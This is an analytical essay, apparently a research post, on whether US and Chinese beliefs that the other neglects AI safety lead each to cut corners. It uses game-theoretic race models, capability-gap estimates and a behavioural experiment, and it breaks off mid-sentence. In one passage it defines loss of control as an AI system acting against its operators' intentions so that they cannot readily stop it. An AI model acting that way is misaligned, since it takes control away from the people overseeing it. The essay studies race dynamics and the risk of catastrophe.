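# Does believing that a rival neglects AI safety lead a country to neglect it too?

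## The argument and the terms it uses

The United States and China build the most capable general-purpose AI systems in the world, known as frontier AI. Firms do most of this work, and each country's government sees the technology as important to its standing against the other. Before releasing such a system, a firm can look for ways the system might do harm and hold it back if it finds any. These checks take time, and according to a familiar argument, rivalry leads both countries to spend less time on them. In this argument, people in each country come to believe that the other will neglect the checks, decide that they can't spare the time either, and so help bring about the neglect they feared from the other.

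The harm in this argument is corner-cutting, which means releasing or training an AI system with less testing, protection or delay than the developer would choose if it had no rival. A firm cuts corners, for example, if it tests for one month when it would have tested for three without a rival. Releasing a model quickly because there is good reason to think it harmless does not count. The supposed cause is perceived recklessness, the belief that a rival takes little care over safety, whether or not that belief is true.

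### Five links

Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. One side believes that the other neglects safety.
2. It infers that its own care will cost it the lead.
3. It relaxes a standard.
4. The other side notices.
5. The other side, which had its own suspicions, takes the change as confirmation, and the sequence can start again with the roles swapped.

Nothing in the list requires the initial belief to be true. Suppose Chinese developers are careful but American officials think they are not. If American standards fall as a result and Chinese standards follow, the officials' belief will become true because they acted on it.

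Each link needs its own evidence. Speeches and testimony give some evidence of beliefs about a rival, but people who talk about China in public often have something to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells a story in which Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Private papers, or surveys of people with nothing to gain, would be better evidence of what people believe.

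Evidence for the inference about the lead would ideally show decision-makers connecting a particular safeguard with a particular reduction in that lead. A general remark that China will not wait is too vague to count.

The relaxed standard is probably the hardest link to establish. It requires a standard that existed beforehand, a dated change, and some reason to think that the belief about the rival caused the change, since money, ideology or a domestic competitor could also have caused it. Some changes can be traced in published documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act outside human control. A system card is published with a model and reports its safety tests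 and their results. Outsiders can see a weakened framework or a missing system card, but they may never learn that a firm ran a test for one week when it had planned on four.

Showing that the other side noticed the change requires finding officials or engineers there who cite it. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, gave the publication Transformer one small example. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single comment, and it concerns an announcement rather than an abandoned safeguard. Confirmation would also require a record of how careful Chinese decision-makers thought the Americans were both before and after the change, since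 someone who always thought them careless may not have changed their mind at all.

### Fast, careless or insincere

Three different beliefs tend to go under the single phrase "but China".

One belief is that the rival is fast, which involves no view about safety. Even a competitor that was careful about safety, if it were two months behind, would overtake a leader that paused for three, so every week the leader spends on testing shortens its lead. When the Beijing firm Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The strength of his argument doesn't depend on how long Moonshot tested the model.

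Believing that the rival is careless leads a country to cut corners in a different way. A careless rival doesn't spend the time on safety that a careful one does, so it will be closer than one would expect from its talent and chips. The rival's carelessness also makes one's own care look futile. If an accident can happen in someone else's laboratory and spread across borders, a month of testing at home does less to prevent it. Sacks came close to making this argument in January 2025, when he said that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

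Another belief is that the rival's safety talk is a tactic, which discredits people at home who argue for safeguards. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, replied that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers who asked for more regulation were "walking right into it". On this view a proposal for a common standard is a trap and its American supporters are dupes, so the standard loses its defenders. This belief is also the most resistant to evidence. A strict new Chinese rule is evidence against the idea that China is careless, but anyone who thinks the safety talk is a tactic can treat the rule as part of it.

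Test scores can help show whether China is moving fast on AI, but not whether it is careless about safety. Evidence of carelessness would have to come from its rules, its safety tests and what firms do with the results.

### The security dilemma and two games

Political scientists have long used the term "security dilemma" for fears that reinforce each other. Steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind, and both can end up less safe even though neither wished the other harm. Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the best-known treatment of the idea, argues that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when neither side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

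Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that governments will probably disagree about who is ahead. Analysts also disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Some of those cited in the paper fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures would work.

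A missing safeguard is harder to observe than the weapons in the classic case. A neighbour can see a new missile, but outsiders can tell that a developer has left out a safeguard only if they already knew about it.

Whether a country's beliefs about its rival affect its own approach to AI safety depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cutting corners whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both were careful, so believing that the rival is reckless changes nothing. In an assurance game, each side prefers to be careful if the other is careful, and to cut corners if the other does. A mistaken belief that the rival is cutting corners can therefore make a careful country careless, and better information might reverse the change. Researchers use formal models of AI races to work out when each description fits.

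We cannot tell which game people are in just from how they behave. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of people who play chess at an event where all the prizes are for winning at checkers. Their playing chess does not make the event a chess tournament. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not mean that going very fast is the best selfish strategy, since they may be playing the wrong game.

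### From a warning to a slogan

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence circles began to talk of a race. Much of this discussion descends from a paper that two University of Cambridge researchers wrote that November, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They distinguished the narrative of a race from an actual race and warned that both carry risks, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance. If the narrative alone can do this damage, a country can give up its safeguards for a race that nobody else is running. Their concern was belief in a race, though, which is not quite the same as believing that a rival neglects safety.

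*Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, also warned that the arms-race story misrepresented the risks of AI and created new ones. It argued that falling behind was not the real danger. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, worried in 2023 that states racing each other might ignore ethical principles altogether if an advantage seemed urgent enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the "AI race" as one of four main sources of catastrophe and defines it as competition that compels actors to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them.

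Over the same years, companies drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, ran a website warning that it would let China take the lead. The premise then reached the White House. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that President Trump rescinded Biden's order, with its basic safety-reporting requirements, as one of his first acts, and that six months later his administration published an action plan entitled "Winning the Race" that called for cutting red tape. This order of events fits the chain but does not show that fear of China caused the decisions, since an administration that dislikes regulation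 would have had reason enough to make them without that fear.

Sometimes the same person has called for winning the AI race and warned of its dangers. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Later that year he co-wrote a strategy paper. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he and his co-authors warned that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

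Rendall and colleagues, a group of three philosophers and political scientists, give the current version of the argument, which is that even responsible leaders may cut corners on safety if they think whoever reaches superintelligence first could dominate everyone else. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the belief that there is a race spreads. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were set on racing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) explicitly includes the belief that a rival is careless, and expects leaders who lack information about the other side's testing to assume the worst.

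### Who believes and who decides

"The US" and "China" each refer to at least two kinds of actor. The American actors are the firms, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the government, which includes the White House, Congress and agencies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, has authority over these Chinese firms. One such body is TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which also drafts AI safety standards.

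These actors do not all think alike. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have spoken of building AGI, but China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention it, as Transformer reports. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for chip controls to stop China from building "powerful AI first".

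A government's belief is therefore distinct from a company's decision. An official who thinks China is reckless can repeal a rule or block a new one, but the company decides how long to test a model, and it considers its American competitors and investors as well as China. US officials could be fully convinced that China is reckless without any company shortening a single test. A company could also rush a release to beat a competitor in San Francisco and cite China as the reason. For an official's belief to change a company's conduct, something has to link the two, such as the repeal of a rule that the company had followed only because it had to.

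### How far behind Chinese models are

How much a country loses by delaying depends on how close its rival is. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by about as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian quotes the essay in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. A two-month delay would cut a seven-month lead to five months, but it would put a country with a one-month lead behind its rival.

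On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every frontier model on the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the field. The US standards agency NIST, to which CAISI belongs, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, as Inc. Russia reports. Britain's AI Security Institute has instead measured the lag of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The institute estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

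Estimates in percentages sound far more alarming. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The Bloomberg figure comes from one leaderboard, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. When the leading models' scores are this close, a difference of a couple of points can represent many months of work.

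Harder tests pull the two countries apart again. When the British institute and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 real browser vulnerabilities to exploit, it scored 32.2 per cent against an average of 76.2 for the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so this compares ability and not the versions that the public can use.)

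In the most recent estimate, which is also one of the longer ones, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). He attributes this partly to chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of a stronger one. Four to nine months seems a fair summary of the estimates, though the amount of progress made in a month varies. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi guessed six months for that model and added that the months are "denser now", meaning that more progress fits into each.

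*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that someone considering a slowdown needs to know how large the gap would be if the United States slowed, which even a perfect measurement of the current gap would not show. Some Chinese capability comes from American models, through distillation and other channels. If, for illustration, half of China's rate of progress came from that source and stopped when American progress stopped, a four-month American pause would shorten the American lead by two months, not four.

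Decision-makers also don't necessarily go by the measured gap. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and asked them how big a lead would be enough. None of them had a clear answer.

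## When a careless rival makes carelessness pay

People in Washington who want a bigger lead before slowing down worry about how much harm losing it would do. Whether a rival's carelessness is a reason to be careless oneself depends partly on that harm, and also on the value of winning and the chance of a disaster. A small change in any of the three can reverse the answer. The numbers in the following example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

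### An invented race

Two countries, A and B, are each building a powerful AI system. Each must choose whether to be careful or cut corners without knowing the other's choice. Each rates winning the race at 100, losing it at 20, and a disaster, which would hit them both, at 0.

If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57.

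If only A cuts corners, it wins 70 per cent of the time, but the chance of disaster rises to 30 per cent. A can then expect 0.7 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) = 53.2, and B can expect 0.7 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20) = 30.8.

If both cut corners, the odds of winning are even again and the chance of disaster is 45 per cent, so each can expect 0.55 × 60 = 33.

In this assurance game, A does best by matching what it believes B is doing. If A is sure that B is careful, cutting corners would lower A's payoff from 57 to 53.2, so A is careful too. If A is sure that B is cutting corners, doing the same raises A's payoff from 30.8 to 33.

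A will rarely be sure whether B will cut corners. If A puts the chance at p, it can expect 57 − 26.2p by being careful and 53.2 − 20.2p by cutting corners. The two are equal when p is 3.8/6, or about 63 per cent, so A does better by cutting corners only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is higher than that.

Suppose that B is in fact careful but A puts the chance of corner-cutting at 70 per cent. A then cuts corners. If B finds out, it does better by cutting corners too, which makes A's belief true. Both end up with 33 when they could have had 57. Neither will go back to being careful on its own, because that would leave it 2.2 worse off. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides being careful is also an equilibrium, and A's mistaken belief has moved them from the good one to the bad one.

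When B cuts corners, it becomes worthwhile for A to do the same, because A's caution then does less to prevent disaster. Cutting corners raises A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever B does. But it raises the chance of disaster by 25 points if B is careful (from 5% to 30%), and by only 15 if B is already cutting corners (from 30% to 45%).

### Changing one number at a time

Suppose that A and B each rate the other's victory as badly as a disaster, at 0 instead of 20. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. When both cut corners, each ends up with 27.5 instead of the 47.5 they would get if neither did.

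If we set losing back to 20 and raise the chance of disaster when both are careless from 45 to 55 per cent, each country does better by being careful, whatever the other does. This holds for A even if it is certain that B will be careless.

| | Rival careful: care / cut | Rival cuts corners: care / cut | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing rated 20, 45% disaster if both cut | 57 / 53.2 | 30.8 / 33 | Matching the rival |
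| Losing rated 0, 45% disaster if both cut | 47.5 / 49 | 21 / 27.5 | Cutting corners |
| Losing rated 20, 55% disaster if both cut | 57 / 53.2 | 30.8 / 27 | Care |

So correcting a country's belief about its rival changes its conduct only when it does best by matching the rival. It is hard to say how often that happens in real life, but in the example the conditions are fairly narrow. With everything else held fixed, both sides have to rate losing between about 6 and 30. The chance of disaster when both cut corners has to stay below about 49 per cent, not far above the 45 per cent I chose.

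Even within that range, the amount of suspicion needed to justify cutting corners varies a lot. If A rates losing at 10 instead of 20, it should cut corners once it thinks B is about 21 per cent likely to do so. The more people dread a rival's victory, the less evidence of its recklessness they need before they give up being careful, and if they dread it enough they need none. An American official who thinks Chinese dominance would be about as bad as a catastrophe would have no reason to favour more caution even if a US-China dialogue showed that Chinese laboratories test their models thoroughly.

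The example treats the chance that B cuts corners and how bad it would be to lose to B as separate numbers, but in practice the same belief could affect both. Someone who thinks China is careless may also expect it to run a powerful system carelessly after winning, and so consider losing worse. Perceived recklessness could then turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which good news about China's safety tests this year would no longer be enough to persuade its rival to be careful.

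When people disagree about which game they are in, they are often disagreeing about these numbers. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

### Trust and the price of trusting

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate by developing AI responsibly on the understanding that others will too. The conditions are high trust between developers, a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a large shared loss if nobody does, a small loss for a company that cooperates when others don't, and little to gain by exploiting a careful rival.

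All five appear in the invented race. Trust is the probability A assigns to B being careful. The shared gain is the 57 that each gets when both are careful, and the shared loss is the drop to 33 when neither is. A company that cooperates by being careful gets 30.8 if its rival is careless, and one that exploits a careful rival gets 53.2.

How much the two sides need to trust each other depends on the payoffs, so changing the payoffs could keep A careful even if A trusted B no more than before. Suppose that a safeguard, such as an agreement to share the benefits of AI, raised the careful loser's payoff from 30.8 to 32 and left the other payoffs unchanged. A would then stay careful until it thought B was 79 per cent likely to cut corners, up from 63 per cent.

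Askell and colleagues propose several remedies, including correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development and opening more of it to oversight. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, which is similar to the argument that a country may neglect safety because it believes its rival does.

They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that it may not. A latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If that outweighs the benefits of being first, a company has much less reason to hurry. Their analysis also concerns companies, which courts and regulators can punish for selling unsafe products, whereas no court has comparable power over the United States and China.

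### Knowing how able the rival is

In the invented race, A is unsure whether B will be careful. Many formal models instead deal with uncertainty about how capable the rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one that researchers still cite.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. (In the invented race, where losing is worth 20 out of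 100, enmity is 0.8.) Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, ability matters more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model under three conditions, which differ only in what teams know about capabilities:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** Every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.
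- **Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] when μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] otherwise.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The leading team chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] when μ is below *e*. Otherwise one adds (μ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*] to that.

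The formula for the case where nobody knows anything balances two effects. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But its own victory, which has probability 1/*n*, becomes more dangerous by ε. The two effects cancel out when *s* = μ/(*en*).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability. It is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. Halving the enmity lowers the last two figures to about 19 and 23 per cent.

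Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a team that has it can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A leader that sees a rival right behind it gives up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if that capability is low, but it then wins only if the others are weak as well. Armstrong and colleagues call this danger "the curse of too much information". Keeping capabilities private isn't always safer, though. With two teams and both enmity and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when capabilities are private and 67 per cent when they are public.

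The paper doesn't model mistaken beliefs about safety, though a footnote mentions uncertainty about safety levels as a possible refinement. Each team correctly works out how much safety a rival of any given capability will choose, so no team wrongly thinks another reckless. The "curse" is therefore a reason for caution about revealing how capable each country's AI systems are, but it gives no reason to keep safety tests secret. If the paper's model is right, news that Chinese systems are only a few months behind could make American developers less careful even if everybody knew that Chinese developers were careful.

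Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a later paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Here, too, the uncertainty is about how capable the others are.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single finishing line, and they count only the winner's precautions. In their model, a careless team that loses does no harm, but a real laboratory in second place can still have an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects everyone equally. A country that expected an accident to fall mostly on its rival would have less reason to be careful than the formulas imply.

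### Falling behind

Chinese AI models trail American ones on most measures, and it isn't obvious whether this gap makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) address the question in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, by modeling a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying a more capable version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

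Stafford and colleagues find that a state far behind has little to gain from taking risks, since it would probably lose anyway. A state that is closer, and that would hate to see the other win, has a reason to gamble, which may lead the leader to take greater risks too. If the laggard then catches up, the shared danger falls, whereas catching up raises the danger when enmity is only moderate or the laggard is very weak. They compare this to the end of a running race, where runners who are neck and neck won't risk being caught cheating and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cheating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory test of a similar idea.

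A gap of four to nine months could put China in either position, depending on how much China would mind an American victory and whether a gamble could close the gap. The model doesn't include estimates for either factor.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the world more dangerous, an effect they call risk compensation. To illustrate with my own figures, suppose a state is about to deploy a modest system with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, because the strongest version carries a 40 per cent chance. Researchers then reduce the strongest version's risk to 25 per cent. If that is enough to tempt the state into deploying it, the danger rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Beyond a certain level of safety, any further improvement does reduce the danger, and that level is lower when enmity is high.

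In their model, perceived recklessness can do harm in another way. A state may deploy a risky technology early to stop its rival from deploying it even more recklessly. It may do so even if it cares little about winning for its own sake, because it thinks its own haste is less dangerous than its rival's. If both states think this, both will deploy early.

All this depends on the assumption that whoever first makes the technology work gains a decisive military or political advantage. If leads in AI turn out to be temporary, a country that has fallen behind can wait for the next round of models and has less reason to take safety risks to win this one.

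### A rival that might never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), another paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is the closest match to perceived recklessness. It studies two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Further development may set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The danger depends on whichever firm is ahead, so it lasts until both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

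When the risk is low compared with the profits, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other does, as in an assurance game.

If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, they never go beyond the point where the percentage gain in a firm's future profits from a little more development no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will want to stop too.

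Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, and let news of a stop arrive late. To isolate the effect of trust, they look at a case in which each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did.

When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm gains nothing by stopping alone if its rival will never stop, because the danger continues and the firm loses its share of the profits. So two sensible firms can destroy themselves because each thinks the other will never stop. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on which they expect. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

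Improving trust would therefore help a lot, but better monitoring does not always help. If a firm can find out quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for confirmation before stopping itself, so both may wait and neither stops. At moderate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can eliminate the chance of an early stop, while much faster detection restores it.

The suspected rival in this model ignores both profit and danger. People who call China careless usually mean something milder, for example that a Chinese laboratory tests for two weeks where an American one would test for six. Such a laboratory might well respond to evidence or an offer, so the low-trust result probably overstates how hopeless such a rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how large the risk is. American and Chinese officials may disagree about that, and one side could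 mistake the other's honest optimism for recklessness.

### Progress behind closed doors

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than the firms can advance by racing. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, and no risk otherwise. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

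A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The result depends on how much risk racing brings, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single number. If that number is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms always to race. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

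With *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the risk is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. Whether the leader should slow down depends entirely on what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to begin pacing once it has caught up, slowing down is worthwhile. If it expects the rival to race for ever, racing at once gives it 0.3448, about 1.5 per cent more than the 0.3396 it would get by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races.

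The range in which expectations matter is (1 − *g*)β wide. This range exists only because a rival's progress does harm, and it narrows as safety research speeds up.

The analysis so far assumes that firms can see each other's progress. In practice, a laboratory may use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay *L* before a rival sees what a firm has built. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the rival can respond. If *g* is 0.5, a six-month delay gives it a lead of three months of full-speed progress. For a range of risks, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than some limit.

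Beyond that limit, the firms again face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer pacing but neither can rely on the other to do it. In the invented race, where each side chose only once, information was useless in a prisoner's dilemma. But when a race lasts for years and each side can respond to what it sees, prompt information reduces the gain from cheating, which can make care worthwhile where it otherwise wouldn't be.

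It also seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about capabilities tends to increase the danger. In their older model, a team chooses its safety level only once, so if it learns that a rival is close, it can only respond by taking more risk. In the newer model, a firm can also threaten to speed up if its rival does. I think the United States and China are more like the newer model, since both release systems every few months and watch each other's releases. But the threat works only if each can see the other's unreleased systems soon enough.

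One important assumption is that safety research advances at a rate that everybody can see and no firm can change. In this model, a firm can be careless only by going too fast, so the model doesn't cover a developer that skips a test without speeding up.

### Racing without any misunderstanding

Two countries can both cut corners without either having misjudged the other. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms moves them towards speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether that adds to the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below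 the critical number. The firms can't revise their plans, so the model can't show how they would react as they learned about each other.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (November 2026) tries to measure how much of the pressure comes from the prize for winning. Gan imagines three American laboratories going through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the period takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent.

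Gan asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough to offset the cost of receiving profits a month later. A racing laboratory would require 8.3 per cent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points again offset the delayed profits, and another 0.5 arise because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership.

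The contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they create multiply each other's effects, so the share of the danger explained by the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is over nine-tenths of the way to the 6 per cent reached under the common rule. If the laboratories first had to count all the danger they create, the chance would fall to 33 per cent, and the contest would explain only 39 per cent of the gap between 75 and 6. The contest's share averages 65 per cent over the two orders, but 44 per cent when Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

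I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research into more capable models, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's large share partly follows from that assumption. But these laboratories race even though they have no mistaken beliefs about each other and know what the others will do. Corner-cutting alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks a rival is reckless.

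Gan also finds that if one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on such research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three.

Smaller changes may not draw even that much of a response. When one of *N* evenly matched laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each keeps if it loses. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. The threshold is 8 for four laboratories and 3 for three. For two it is zero, so the other laboratory slows down however small the prize is.

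Gan's laboratories are all American, and extending the formula to countries is my own step. If the formula does apply to countries, the argument that one competitor's carelessness makes others careless is stronger for a race between two governments than for a race among three American companies and dozens of Chinese ones. In the larger race, one competitor's haste could lead the others to slow down.

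## Evidence from experiments, exercises and the Cold War

Formal models assume that each side works out and follows its best response to a rival. Researchers can test whether people actually copy a rival's carelessness. The closest test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han released in July 2026.

### Pairs of strangers in a race

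Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. In each round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

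Unsafe moves also exposed a player who won or tied to the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, even a player who is sure that the rival is careful has a reason to play Unsafe. Suppose that the cap is 60 per cent and the rival plays Safe in every round of a nine-round race. A player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 units. A player who plays Unsafe once wins the whole prize at a risk of under 7 per cent, and earns about 103 units on average. So this is not an assurance game, though players can be held back by the fact that the rival sees an Unsafe move and may answer it with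 another.

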